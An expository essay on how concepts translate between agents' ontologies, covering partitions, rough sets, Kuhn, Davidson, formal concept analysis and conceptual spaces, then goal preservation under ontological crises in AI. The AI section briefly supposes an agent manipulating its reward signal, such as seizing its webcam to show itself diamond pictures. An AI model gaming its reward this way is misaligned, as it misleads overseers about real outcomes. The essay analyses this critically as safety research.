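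Restricted awareness can also make an agent's probabilities wrong. The dollar agent gives "$0 or more" a probability of 1, which is wrong if a negative price is possible. By contrast, an agent that merely fails to separate states can have correct probabilities for all its concepts.

The paper's other example is the platypus, a mammal that lays eggs. An English speaker and a Spanish speaker discuss animals, and both assume that every animal is a mammal or lays eggs. Only the English speaker has heard of the platypus, so the Spanish speaker thinks *mamífero* (mammal) and *pone huevos* (lays eggs) never apply to the same animal.

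For this speaker, the exact translation of *mamífero* is "mammal that does not lay eggs", not "mammal", as a dictionary would have it. "Mammal" has no outer translation in this speaker's language because it includes the platypus. Every Spanish statement in the example has an exact English translation, but some English statements have no exact Spanish translation. Guerdjikova and colleagues prove that this happens whenever one agent's language differs from the other's only by merging some states, leaving some out, or both.

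Other economic models of unawareness begin with several state spaces. In the standard version, which Rathke (2025) describes in *A representation theorem for events within lattice structures of state-spaces*, each level of expressiveness has its own set of states. Projections map each state in a richer space to its description in a poorer one.

In Rathke's example, one space contains only a and not-a, another contains only b and not-b, and a richer space contains c₁, c₂ and c₃. The states c₁ and c₂ project to a, but only c₁ projects to b. If we read c₁ as hot, c₂ as mild and c₃ as cold, then a means "not cold" and b means "hot". Neither small space can represent that whatever is hot is not cold, because each lacks the other's concept. Only the richer space can represent that relation and the combination "not cold and not hot". This model assumes a richer space from the start, whereas Guerdjikova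 and colleagues construct one from a consistent translation.

### The same approximations in computer science

Researchers in several fields have arrived at the same constructions. Guerdjikova and colleagues trace the idea of approximating an event from below and above to Arthur Dempster's 1967 work on imprecise evidence. In the early 1980s, the computer scientist Zdzisław Pawlak built the theory of rough sets on a similar pair of approximations.

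Rough set theory starts from a table of objects and their recorded attributes. Objects with identical entries form a cell. The lower approximation of a set is the union of the cells inside it, and the upper approximation is the union of the cells that overlap it. If two patients have identical records but only one has influenza, both belong to the upper approximation of "has influenza" and neither belongs to the lower. No rule that uses only those records can classify both correctly.

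Abstract interpretation is a method for proving facts about programs without running them on every possible input. An analyser replaces the exact set of values a variable might take with a simpler description. According to Cousot (2003), the best description of a property P is the intersection of all the expressible properties that contain P. The outer translation uses the same formula. In the worst case, the only expressible property that contains P is the set of all states, which amounts to the answer "I don't know". Cousot and Cousot (1992) base the method on Galois connections between exact and approximate properties, and call it a "perfect situation" when every exact property has a unique best approximation.

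The expressible properties need not form a partition. Suppose an analyser can describe a variable only by an interval. If the variable is always either 2 or 8, the smallest interval containing both values runs from 2 to 8, which includes 5. If the program then divides by the variable minus 5, the analyser warns of a division by zero that cannot happen. But it never misses a real division by zero, because the interval contains every value the variable can take.

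Inner translations into intervals are also not always unique. The interval that contains only 2 and the interval that contains only 8 both lie inside the set {2, 8}, but no interval inside the set contains both numbers. In the partition model, a largest inner translation exists because an agent can join any two of its concepts with "or".

### Kuhn's untranslatable taxonomies

Philosophers of science argued about cross-cutting vocabularies for decades before economists modelled them. In *The Road Since Structure* (1990), the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn restated his view that successive scientific theories can be incommensurable. He now meant that some terms of one theory cannot be translated into the other, because the two theories classify the same things differently.

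Kuhn's argument concerns kind terms, such as "dog", "gold" and "planet". Under his no-overlap principle, two kind terms cannot apply to the same thing unless one names a subtype of the other, so nothing is both a dog and a cat. When people come across something like a platypus, which belongs to two supposedly separate kinds, they have to redesign part of the classification rather than just add a word.

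Kuhn's best-known case comes from astronomy. In Ptolemy's system, the planets travel around the Earth and include the Sun and the Moon. In Copernicus's system, they travel around the Sun and include the Earth. The two groups share Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn, but neither contains the other. Kuhn concluded that nobody can express the content of "planets travel around the sun" in Ptolemy's classification. Adding the Copernican word to Ptolemy's vocabulary would create two overlapping kind terms, which Kuhn's no-overlap principle forbids.

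Inner and outer translation apply to sets of objects as well as to sets of states, so we can use them to measure what is lost in translating a concept. For a listener who can say only whether something is a planet in Copernicus's sense, the inner translation of Ptolemy's "planet" is empty, because the Copernican planets include the Earth and the non-planets include the stars, and Ptolemy counted neither as planets. The outer translation is every celestial body. But a listener who can name the bodies individually can pick out exactly the same set by listing the seven that Ptolemy's followers called planets.

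Kuhn would not count such a list as a kind term. In the partition model, any union of cells is a concept, so the model admits many more concepts than a classification like Kuhn's. The two astronomies are also easier to merge in the model. The join splits "planet" into bodies that are planets in both senses, only in Ptolemy's sense, and only in Copernicus's sense. These three groups don't overlap, but neither astronomer used them as kinds.

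He also borrowed an everyday example from the linguist John Lyons. Whenever "the cat sat on the mat" is true, a French speaker can describe the scene accurately with *tapis*, *paillasson*, *carpette* or some other word, but no single French sentence is true in exactly the situations where the English one is.

### Davidson's objection

The philosopher Donald Davidson doubted that anyone could make sense of radically different conceptual schemes. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1973), he argued that we can compare points of view only if we can plot them in a common coordinate system, and that such a system undermines the claim that they are dramatically incomparable. He remarked that Kuhn brilliantly described what things were like before a scientific revolution in the language that came after it.

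Davidson mainly argued against the idea that translation could fail completely. He asked what would justify us in thinking that some creatures had a language if we could translate nothing they uttered. One answer is that their sentences are largely true. But Davidson held that we don't understand truth, as applied to a language, independently of translation. To state when a foreign sentence is true, we have to restate it in our own words. He therefore found no usable test for a scheme that was largely true but untranslatable.

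Davidson accepted that translation can fail locally, but thought that we can recognise such a failure only against a background of successful translation. Even then, it may be unclear whether two people differ in their concepts or in their beliefs. In his example, a ketch sails past and your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." (Both boats have two masts, but the smaller one stands in a different place.) Your companion may have misjudged the position of the mast, or may use the word "yawl" differently from you. Davidson thought that no general principle forces us to choose one explanation over the other. This problem did not arise for the sealed machine in the oil example. The machine never made a mistake, so any change of symbol had to mark the edge of a cell.

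The oil example supports part of the objection. Whenever a consistent translation between two languages exists, even an inexact one, a joint state space can serve as their common coordinate system, so the languages are never wholly incomparable.

But a common coordinate system does not guarantee any shared concepts. At an exchange rate of $15.01 for ¥100, both agents still describe the same prices but share only the two trivial concepts. The word "incommensurable" comes from geometry, where it has a similar meaning. The side and diagonal of a square have no common unit of length, but we can compare them as precisely as we like.

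Howard Sankey, a philosopher of science, replies to Davidson and Hilary Putnam that incommensurability is a failure to translate only between the technical vocabularies of two theories. They had taken it to be a failure to translate an old theory into language as a whole, including the language historians use to describe the failure. On Sankey's account, a historian can therefore explain in modern English why an old term has no equivalent in modern theory. The case of the planets fits this account, since translation fails between the two technical senses of "planet" but succeeds once the listener can use the names of individual bodies.

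### Learning a term instead of translating it

In 1983, Kuhn replied to Davidson and Putnam by distinguishing interpretation from translation (Melogno 2020). An interpreter can understand a foreign term by learning how its speakers use it, even if the interpreter's own language has no equivalent. In 1990 Kuhn wrote that this process "produces bilinguals, not translators". Historians who learn the older meanings of terms can make sense of passages that once looked like nonsense.

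In the partition model, an agent learns a term by adding boundaries. The dollar agent can learn "¥500 to ¥700" by splitting two of its cells, one at $75 and the other at $105. It then has 32 cells instead of 30 and can still express everything it could before. To learn all the yuan concepts, it needs ten new boundaries in total, which give it the 40 cells of the join. If its ontology had no negative prices, it would have to add states as well as boundaries to learn terms for them.

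The dollar agent can use a new boundary only if it can tell which side of it a price is on. If it sees prices only on a display that rounds them down to a multiple of $10, it can learn that "¥500 to ¥700" starts at $75 but still can't tell whether a price shown as $70 is in that range.

Kuhn's bilinguals also do not form the join. They keep the two vocabularies apart and must always remember which community they are talking to, because the same word may make a different statement in each. He thought this separation helped science, since specialists with their own vocabularies can together solve more problems than a community with a single one. But it also leaves the bilinguals with fewer concepts. A trader who knew both price scales but never combined them would have only the concepts that one agent or the other already had, about 1.07 billion in all. With the joint language, the trader would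 have about a thousand times as many, including "$75 to $80".

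## What do partitions leave out of a conceptual framework?

The joint language for oil prices has about 1.1 trillion concepts, most of which no trader would use. One of these is "from $10 to $15, or from $75 to $80, or from $210 to $220". In the partition model, it is as much a concept as "below $30", because both are unions of cells. The model does not mark the few unions that an agent thinks or talks in.

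Bittner and Smith, in *A Theory of Granular Partitions*, trace the problem to set theory, where the species cat and the collection {the moon, Napoleon, justice} are equally good sets. Zoologists have a class for rabbits but none for "rabbits and jellyfish". Mormann (1993), in *Natural predicates and topological structures of conceptual spaces*, also argues that set theory alone cannot separate natural predicates from unnatural ones, and adds mathematical structure to do so.

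### Goodman's "grue"

The philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue" shows why this matters. *What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts* (Otsuka, 2024) gives a version in which "grue" covers green things observed before a certain time t and blue things observed after it. Suppose t is next New Year's Day. Every emerald examined so far was green, so every one was also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit this evidence equally well, but they lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined next year. *Conceptual Spaces* (Scholz, 2023) describes Goodman's riddle as how to tell the predicates we may use in such inferences from those we may not.

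A partition gives no reason to prefer the concept "green" to "grue". For example, a partition might have four cells: green and seen before t, blue and seen before t, green and seen after t, and blue and seen after t. The unions of these cells give 16 concepts. "Green" is the union of the two green cells, and "grue" is the union of the first and last cells. Exchanging the two cells seen after t turns "green" into "grue" but leaves the partition unchanged.

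Suppose one agent thinks in terms of green and blue, and another in terms of grue and "bleen" (blue before t, green after it). Because both know the date, they have the same partition, and every concept of one has an exact translation for the other. Yet after seeing the same thousand green emeralds, the first agent expects emeralds to be green after t, and the second expects them to be blue. Someone who compiles a dictionary before t by watching which things each agent applies its words to will match "green" with "grue", and won't discover the mistake until after t.

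Goodman's own answer was that "green" is entrenched, meaning that people have used it successfully in many past inferences. This is little help with an agent whose past inferences nobody has recorded.

### Typical members and relations

A partition also doesn't represent how typical each member of a cell is. Otsuka notes that people are slower and less reliable at classifying an eel as a fish than at classifying a trout as one, but a partition puts both in the same cell without distinguishing them.

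Partitions also leave out relations between objects. If Ann, Bob and Carol all have different heights, there are six possible orders. "Ann is taller than Bob" is true in three of them, and so is "Bob is taller than Carol". Only one order makes both true, and in that order Ann is taller than Carol, so the partition model captures the inference. But it represents each sentence as a separate set of orders and doesn't record that "taller than" occurs in both. Translating the first sentence therefore doesn't help with translating the second, and for a hundred people there are 9,900 such sentences.

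### Formal concept analysis

The mathematician Rudolf Wille introduced formal concept analysis, and wrote its standard textbook with Bernhard Ganter. It starts from a table of objects and attributes instead of a set of states:

| | flies | mammal |
|---|---|---|
| duck | yes | no |
| bat | yes | yes |
| dog | no | yes |

As Kent (2018) explains, Wille regarded a concept as a unit of thought with two parts. Its extent is the set of objects that belong to it, and its intent is the set of attributes that these objects share. Each part must determine the other. One can find a concept by choosing some objects, listing every attribute they share, and then collecting every object that has all those attributes. The collected objects and the listed attributes form a formal concept.

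If we start with the duck, the list contains only "flies", and the animals that fly are the duck and the bat. So {duck} is not an extent, but {duck, bat} is. The duck and the dog have no attribute in common, and every animal satisfies an empty list, so starting with these two leads to all three animals. The table yields four formal concepts:

- duck, bat and dog, with no shared attributes
- duck and bat, which share "flies"
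- bat and dog, which share "mammal"
- bat alone, with "flies" and "mammal"

The same table also induces a partition. *A mosaic of Chu spaces and Channel Theory* (Fields and Glazebrook, 2018) treats two objects as equivalent when they share all their attributes. All three rows differ, so the partition has three cells, which give eight unions. The four unions that are not extents are the empty set, {duck}, {dog} and {duck, dog}. If we add the columns "does not fly" and "not a mammal", three of these become extents. Only {duck, dog} is still not an extent, because any list of attributes that covers both the duck and the dog also covers the bat.

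The gap widens quickly in larger tables. *Formalising Concepts as Grounded Abstractions* (Clark, Lerchner and colleagues, 2021) uses a related definition, in which a concept specifies values for some features and leaves the others open. For example, its "cannonball" is black, circular and heavy, and can be in any position. The paper's five colours, four shapes, three weights and five positions give 300 complete descriptions and therefore 2³⁰⁰ unions, a number with 91 digits. But there are only 6 × 5 × 4 × 6 = 720 concepts, because each feature either has one of its values or stays open.

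The formal concepts within a single framework form a lattice, with more general concepts higher. The meet of "flies" and "mammal" is the more specific concept "flying mammal", and their join is the smallest concept that includes both, which here is all three animals. The lattice of partitions is a different structure, whose members are whole ontologies. Three animals have five partitions, and our table determines one of them.

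This method excludes "grue" if the columns of the table are "green", "blue", "seen before t" and "seen after t". Ten of the 16 unions are extents, and "grue" is not among them, because a green thing seen before t and a blue thing seen after t have no attribute in common. If we replace the colour columns with "grue" and "bleen", "grue" becomes an extent and "green" stops being one. Whoever draws up the table has to choose the columns. Otsuka points out that this takes knowledge of the subject, and that getting it from human experts was one of the main obstacles for early AI.

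Translation between two frameworks now means matching one concept lattice to another. In *Conceptual Alignment with Formal Concept Analysis*, Priss defines an alignment as a one-to-one match between parts of two lattices that keeps more general concepts above more specific ones. Concepts outside those parts have no counterpart. In one of her examples, a baby handling everyday objects learns to align "heavy" with "large" and "light" with "small", and is then surprised by a small but heavy lead ball or a large but light polystyrene ball.

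The shape of a lattice may not be enough to find the right match. In the animal lattice, "flies" and "mammal" both lie directly below the top concept and directly above "flying mammal". A dictionary that swapped them would preserve the order, much as the reversed phrase book for yuan prices passed every consistency test. One duck that both agents can classify would be enough to reveal the error, because a duck flies but is not a mammal.

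### Channels between classifications

Jon Barwise and Jerry Seligman built a theory of information, channel theory, around such shared instances. Fields and Glazebrook set out its definitions. A classification consists of tokens (the instances), types, and a record of which tokens are of which types, so it contains the same information as a table of objects and attributes. An infomorphism links a classification A to a classification C by two maps in opposite directions. One map takes each type α of A to a type f(α) of C, and the other takes each token c of C to a token f(c) of A. The maps must satisfy one condition:

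f(c) is of type α in A if and only if c is of type f(α) in C.

A channel consists of several classifications, all linked in this way to a common one called the core. Suppose the dollar agent and the yuan agent each write down the oil price on a slip of paper every day, using their own ranges. Each agent's slips are the tokens of that agent's classification. The core's tokens are the days, and its types are statements about the price on a day. One infomorphism takes each day to that day's dollar slip, and takes "$70 to $80" to the statement that the price was in that range. The condition requires Tuesday's dollar slip to read "$70 to $80" exactly when Tuesday's price was in that range. A second infomorphism does the same for the yuan slips, so each day connects one dollar slip with one yuan slip.

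Translation is then a regularity among these connections. Whenever the yuan slip reads "¥500 to ¥600", the dollar slip from the same day reads "$70 to $80" or "$80 to $90". If the yuan agent was ill on some days, the dollar slips from those days are not connected to any yuan slip, so the channel gives no translation for them.

Priss objects that the theory has no algorithm for building a channel. We can observe the infomorphisms once somebody has supplied the classifications and the channel, but supplying them is much of the work. In the oil example, we pair the slips by their dates. Without the dates, we would have two piles of slips and many ways to pair them.

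Priss suggests that the shared structure could instead grow out of the frameworks it connects. Her example is the concept of a knife, which combines how a knife looks and feels, how people hold it, and what the word sounds like. As these components repeatedly occur together, the lattices they come from adjust to one another. She presents this as a thought experiment about the brain and does not give a working procedure.

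If every instance is already paired, we can return to partitions by treating each connection as a state. Each agent's types then divide up the same set of states.

### Granular partitions

Bittner and Smith developed their theory of "granular partitions" for the lists, maps and classifications that people make. They describe these partitions as only distantly related to the usual mathematical kind. A granular partition is a tree of labelled cells. One cell contains all the others, and a finite chain connects it to each of them. If two cells overlap, one must lie inside the other. A checklist of passing cars with one box for "red cars" and another for "Chevrolets" breaks this rule, and its user will probably count red Chevrolets twice. Kuhn's no-overlap principle puts much the same restriction on kind terms.

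The cells can represent parts as well as kinds. In an example from Bittner, Smith and Donnelly's *Systems of granular partitions*, the largest cell stands for a man named Fred, and the two cells inside it stand for his head and his limbs. His nose has no cell because the partition doesn't go into that much detail. His torso has none either, perhaps because only the parts that stick out are relevant. In an ordinary partition, an agent with concepts for Fred, his head and his limbs could get "torso" by subtracting the head and limbs from Fred. Here it cannot, because what remains after removing some cells need not be a cell.

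Bittner and Smith also allow empty cells. A person who believes that dodos still exist makes a different mistake from one who believes in a planet closer to the Sun than Mercury. "Dodos" and "planets inside Mercury's orbit" are different labelled cells in a classification, even though they are the same empty set when treated as sets of existing things. *A taxonomy of granular partitions* (2001) classifies such frameworks by how much of the part-whole structure they represent, how complete they are and how much redundancy they contain.

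Bittner and colleagues say that one framework refines another if every cell in the second has a matching cell in the first, with the same label, object and nesting. A framework can also extend another to cover a new area, as when a list of American states is expanded to include European ones. To combine two frameworks, we look for a third that contains both, such as one that joins a description of Fred's left side to a description of his right.

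These definitions require the labels to match, so they assume a common vocabulary. If the vocabularies differed, we would have to drop that requirement and match cells by the objects they pick out. "Torso" would then have no exact match in the framework that has cells only for Fred, his head and his limbs. The smallest cell containing the torso is the one for the whole of Fred.

An ordinary partition works just as well if the lowest cells cover everything and never overlap, and the agent can combine them freely. Postal districts that an office can group however it likes are an example.

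### Conceptual spaces

The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors represents concepts geometrically. Hernández Conde, in *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces*, summarises the general framework: the dimensions are ways in which objects can differ, each point represents an object, each region represents a concept, and objects are more similar the closer together they are. One measure of distance that Otsuka gives is

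d(a, b) = Σ wᵢ |xᵢ(a) − xᵢ(b)|,

where xᵢ(a) is the value of object a on dimension i, and the weight wᵢ is the importance of that dimension. We can apply this to the animal table by writing 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". If "flies" has weight 3 and "mammal" has weight 1, the bat is at distance 1 from the duck and 3 from the dog. If we exchange the weights, the bat is closer to the dog. Two agents can therefore have the same table, and the same partition, but disagree about which animal a bat resembles more.

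This model also includes each concept's typical members, which a partition leaves out. Suppose an agent has prototypes for three concepts, a "cheap" oil price of $20, a "normal" one of $60 and a "high" one of $120, and assigns every price to the nearest prototype. The boundaries fall halfway between prototypes, at $40 and $90. An agent with prototypes at $30, $50 and $130 has the same boundaries. Under the partition model, their ontologies are identical, although the first agent's best example of a normal price is $60 and the second's is $50.

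Bittner and Smith's *Granular Partitions and Vagueness* offers an alternative to representing graded membership by distance from a prototype. It holds that nothing in the world is vague, and that a vague word has several precise meanings that fit it equally well. On that view, we could represent "high oil price" by a family of partitions, with boundaries at $88, $89, $90 and so on. A price of $150 would be high in all of them, but $89 would be high only in some.

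Gärdenfors responds to "grue" by proposing that a natural property is a convex region, which contains every point between any two of its points. Suppose one dimension is hue, running from 0 to 1 for green and from 1 to 2 for blue, and the other is the date of observation. An object of hue 0.9 examined three days before t is grue, and so is one of hue 1.5 examined one day after t. The point halfway between them has hue 1.2 and a date one day before t. A blue object examined before t is not grue, so "grue" is not convex. "Green" is convex because it covers the same range of hues on every date.

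This answer depends on the choice of dimensions. If an agent's hue scale swapped its green and blue halves at time t, "grue" would be the straight band and "green" the broken one. Scholz disputes Gärdenfors's claim to have solved the riddle, and stresses that the riddle's larger question is what justifies our practice of inference. Convexity may describe which concepts people find natural without showing that people are right to rely on them. Hernández Conde argues against the convexity requirement itself.

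Gärdenfors's geometry is the closest of these models to how neural networks store information. We can treat an activation as a point in a space with many dimensions, and Otsuka explains that training tends to put similar things near each other. Word2vec, for example, learns such points for words, and might fit a vocabulary of 10,000 words into a few hundred dimensions. Subtracting the point for "male" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "female" leads close to "queen". Clark and colleagues write that Gärdenfors's geometry "fits naturally with representation learning". However, Otsuka notes that the dimensions a network learns usually have no meaning, whereas Gärdenfors's represent qualities such as hue or weight.

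A translation between two such spaces maps the points of one to the points of the other and keeps similar things close together. A concept's translation is the region where its points end up. The distances also let us measure how large an error is. At the altered exchange rate, for example, translating "¥400 to ¥600" as "$60 to $90" misses each boundary by only a few cents. But a mapping that preserves distances can still be wrong, as the reversed phrase book is, so the translator still needs some instances that both agents have classified.

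Clark and colleagues describe how to turn a continuous feature back into a partition by cutting its range into "buckets" at chosen thresholds. This loses nothing that matters if the agent's behaviour depends only on the bucket, as a thermostat's does.

### When a partition is enough

The broker who cannot tell $95 from $102 will still sell at the wrong time if we add prototypes, labels or a hierarchy to its price ranges. A partition that includes every distinction an agent can make is therefore enough to show when the agent cannot carry out an instruction. A partition is also enough to show when an engineer could build a device to carry out an instruction, if the engineer can program any union of cells into the device.

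Knowing an agent's partition is not enough to predict how it will apply a word it learned from examples to new cases. The agents who think in "green" and "grue" have the same four cells. But if a shopkeeper teaches both of them the word "green" using this year's stones, then orders a green emerald from each next year, the shopkeeper could receive one green stone and one blue one.

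## Can a goal survive when an agent replaces its ontology?

An agent that learns may have to translate its own earlier concepts. Decision theory usually represents a goal as a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to states the agent prefers. When the agent adopts a new model whose states have no such numbers, it faces what De Blanc called an ontological crisis.

His example is an agent that must keep a region of space at a certain temperature. In classical physics, the movement of atoms determines the temperature, so a programmer can write the goal in terms of atoms. A quantum model may contain no clearly defined atoms, and then the agent cannot score the outcomes it predicts.

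One way to avoid the crisis is to define the goal by what the agent perceives, because a new theory doesn't change the list of possible sensor readings. For example, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, tries to maximise a reward signal that it perceives. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people want the agent to change the world, and the signal is only a proxy for those changes. The agent may learn to manipulate the signal.

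### Finer cells and crossing boundaries

A goal carries over easily if the new partition refines the old one. Suppose the yuan agent assigns value 1 to "¥500 or more" and 0 to lower prices, then switches to cells $5 wide. Each new cell lies inside a single old cell and can inherit its value, so "$75 to $80" gets 1 and "$70 to $75" gets 0.

If the agent switches to cells $10 wide instead, the boundary at $75 falls inside "$70 to $80". One option is to give this cell the average value of the prices in it. The average is 0.5 if those prices are all equally likely. But if oil usually trades near the bottom of the range and only one price in ten reaches $75, the average is 0.1. The agent can't determine which figure is right from the new ontology alone, because that ontology doesn't distinguish prices within the cell.

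Averaging is also a choice, since the inner translation of "¥500 or more" would give the cell "$70 to $80" a value of 0 and the outer translation would give it 1. These differences can change what the agent does. Suppose it can either accept a price in "$70 to $80" or take a gamble with a 40% chance of "$80 to $90" and a 60% chance of "$60 to $70". The gamble is worth 0.4, so the agent refuses it if the cell is worth 0.5 and takes it if the cell is worth 0.1.

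### De Blanc's method

In the oil example, we can compare old and new cells because both are sets of prices. De Blanc proposes a method for an agent that has only the two models. He represents each ontology as a finite-state model whose states the agent doesn't observe directly. At each step the agent acts, and the model enters a new state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state. It then produces an observation with probabilities that depend only on the new state.

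A model with n states has an n × n transition matrix Tˣ for each action x. Column j of Tˣ gives the probability of each next state if the agent takes action x in state j. The model also has an output matrix A, whose column j gives the probability of each observation in state j. The old ontology O₀ and the new ontology O₁ may have different numbers of states, but they must have the same actions and observations.

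De Blanc looks for a map φ from new states to old ones. It is probabilistic, so one new state can correspond partly to several old states. If φ(t|s) is the probability that φ assigns to old state t given new state s, the new utility function is

U₁(s) = Σₜ φ(t|s) U₀(t).

Each new state gets the average value of its old counterparts. In the oil example, the value of 0.5 comes from a φ that sends "$70 to $80" to the yuan cells on either side of $75 with equal probability.

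To find φ, De Blanc adds a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones, which need not be an exact inverse. The maps should let each model approximate the other. If we translate a state from O₁ into O₀ with φ, apply an action there, and translate the result back with φ⁻¹, we should end up close to where applying the action directly in O₁ would take us. The same should hold in the other direction, and a state and its translation should lead to similar observations.

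De Blanc measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ p log(p/q). It is zero when Q gives the same probabilities as P, and it grows when Q gives little probability to outcomes that P makes likely. For two matrices, he adds the divergences of their columns. The best pair of maps minimises

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

The two terms with output matrices follow De Blanc's description in words. His printed formula multiplies these matrices by both maps, which their dimensions don't allow.

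### The corridor example

De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares.

A simple search program started from random maps and improved them step by step. It found several local optima, and this was the best result of ten runs, with the values it implies for the original goal and for another possible goal:

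| New square | Old counterpart | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the second square |
|---|---|---|---|
| left end | left end | 0 | 0 |
| second | second | 0 | 1 |
| middle | second (0.503) or third (0.496) | 0 | 0.503 |
| fourth | third | 0 | 0 |
| right end | right end | 1 | 0 |

The agent therefore still tries to reach the right end, as De Blanc thinks it should.

The match between the models is imperfect. If the agent moves right from the middle square, the new model predicts that it will arrive at the fourth. To make the same prediction with the old model, we translate "middle" into roughly equal chances of the old second and third squares. In the old model, a step right moves these to the third square and the right end. Translating back gives a probability of 0.36 for the fourth square and 0.50 for the right end, which is one square too far. No map can remove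 all such errors, because the old model has four states and the new one has five.

The goal in this example is also easy to carry over, because the agent can see when it has reached the right end. A map that sent the new right end anywhere else would predict the wrong observation. Goals about things the agent cannot observe are harder. Suppose a sealed box contains either a real diamond or a fake, and nothing the agent can do would reveal which. A map that swapped the two would score as well as the correct one, because De Blanc's criterion depends only on the structure of the models, not on how their states are labeled.

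De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It is defined only for finite-state models and needs too much computation for large ones. He leaves open what to do if the agent's sensors or motors change, if the two models use time steps of different lengths, or if their states vary continuously.

### The diamond maximiser

Yudkowsky's Arbital entry describes an agent whose goal is to make diamond. This goal seems easy to define, since the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. Yudkowsky gives the agent unlimited computing power, so that any failure comes from the way it represents the world.

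AIXI cannot pursue this goal as it stands. Its hypotheses are arbitrary programs that predict its observations, and no general rule can find diamonds inside such a program. Rewarding the agent for seeing pictures of diamonds would not work either, because it could take over its own webcam and show itself pictures.

Yudkowsky therefore imagines a variant, AIXI-atomic, whose hypotheses all simulate universes made of atoms as physicists understood them around 1900. Each simulated carbon atom is an object of type 6 with a list of the atoms bound to it, so a short program can calculate how much diamond exists in any future the agent considers.

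The agent runs into a problem when it sees evidence of nuclear and quantum physics, because none of its hypotheses describes a universe like ours. The simplest hypothesis that still fits the evidence is a universe of classical atoms containing an enormous computer that simulates quantum physics and controls what the webcam shows. The agent then tries to make diamond in the universe outside the computer, and Yudkowsky finds it unclear what the agent would do as a result.

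Adding hypotheses about smaller particles would not help if the utility function counts no carbon atoms in them. Suppose the agent is 99.9% sure that atoms are made of smaller parts. If every action scores zero in universes where that is true, the agent will choose based only on the 0.1% chance that it is false.

A sensible person would conclude that a carbon atom is an atom with six protons in its nucleus, and would keep making diamonds. Yudkowsky calls this step utility rebinding. He wrote that nobody had a candidate formula for it, although De Blanc's method is arguably one for small models.

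Even a successful rebinding can raise new questions about what to value. Nuclear physics splits "carbon" into isotopes, such as carbon-12, with six neutrons, and carbon-14, with eight. Both could inherit the old value, as the $5 cells did. But an agent that can tell them apart may have reasons to value them differently.

Yudkowsky compares this to the question of whether chimpanzees are persons. People who think of minds as indivisible can treat personhood as all or nothing. Once they learn that minds have parts, they have to decide how much to care about an animal that has only some of those parts, and knowing every fact about chimpanzee brains would not settle that question.

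### Yudkowsky's remedies and an objection

As one remedy, Yudkowsky considers restricting the agent to hypotheses that people know how to read, such as causal models. He hopes that the best such model would already include diamond as a category. (Natural latents are one proposed account of which concepts would survive a change of theory in this way.) But a causal model could also predict the webcam's images by simulating some other program, and diamond would then be as hard to find as before.

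If the model is readable, a program could search it for anything that fits a description of carbon, meaning an object that contains six each of three kinds of smaller object and is bound to four others like itself. It could repeat the search whenever the model changed. A program could also look for the causes of pictures of diamonds, although every picture has several causes, including the camera.

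If a search finds several candidates, the agent could ask its programmers which one they meant, but it has to find the programmers first. If it identifies them as things made of carbon atoms, a change in its model of physics can leave it unable to recognise them too.

A realistic agent would use models at several levels of detail, representing wings for aerodynamics and atoms for chemistry. Yudkowsky knew of no theory of probability for such models and thought developing one would be a good first step. He also considered ontology identification one of the problems people are more likely to be able to avoid in practice, for example if programmers can read changes to the agent's representation quickly enough.

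A commenter on the entry argued that the problem comes from using diamond as the example. Diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write the definition directly into a model of the world, which everyone agrees would fail for more complicated goals. An agent could instead learn from experience what "programmer" refers to, then repeat the same learning process after its model of physics changed. According to the commenter, the philosopher Nick Bostrom seemed to have independently raised the same objection.

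This reply is convincing when programmers and diamonds look the same under the new theory as under the old one. It is less helpful for carbon-14 or chimpanzees, because past uses of a word may not determine whether the word covers a newly recognised case.

### Several problems under one name

In the philosophy master's thesis *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, Pärnpuu (2016) argues that the term "ontology identification problem" covers several problems of different difficulty. Some arise when a model becomes more or less detailed. The easiest of these have bridge laws, which connect a concept in one theory to a concept in another, as when physics explains heat in terms of molecules.

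Translating a concept is harder when it corresponds to many arrangements at a lower level. Two people can both be in pain with different brain activity, and different combinations of genes can produce blue eyes. An agent that knows only one of these combinations wouldn't notice that it was missing the others. In the partition model, "blue-eyed" is a union of many cells of the genetic partition, and each cell can inherit the concept's value, but it is difficult to find them all.

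Pärnpuu, following the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, treats incommensurable theories as the hardest case. Newton and Einstein both explain the motion of the planets, but their concepts of mass have no logical connection. Pärnpuu concludes that an agent would have to understand both theories to carry its goal from one to the other. De Blanc's method requires only that two models predict the same kinds of observations, so it could produce a map between such theories without a logical connection, though perhaps a poor one.

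Another problem is deciding whether an agent should take newly discovered context into account. A robot that drives people to work in order to help the economy might learn astronomy and conclude that its effect on the universe is close to zero. The robot should ignore this wider context. But a program that has processed text only as letters should take punctuation into account after discovering it.

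Pärnpuu suggests that an agent could simulate its goal under both models and keep whichever model gives better results. This works only if the change of model leaves the agent's measure of success intact.

Social concepts are different because people change them. A medical system that defines human beings in purely biological terms might harm a patient with many artificial body parts. The system can learn how the concept of a human being has changed by observing how people speak and behave, but these observations would tell it little about undiscovered physics.

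Pärnpuu treats goals that rest on a false belief as a separate case. If someone in the Middle Ages had built a machine to eradicate disease by killing witches, it would eventually have found that the killings had no effect on disease, but no bridge law connects "witch" to "bacterium".

Pärnpuu expects that a single theory may eventually cover these problems and doesn't claim that they are fundamentally distinct, but recommends working on the easier ones first.

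### Model splintering

In the 2022 AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, the AI safety researcher describes model splintering as the breakdown of the concepts on which people have built a goal. One of his examples is the ether, which physicists once thought filled space and carried light. In a set of slides, Armstrong treats ontological crises as the special case in which models of physics splinter. He applies the same idea to AI systems that fail in situations unlike their training.

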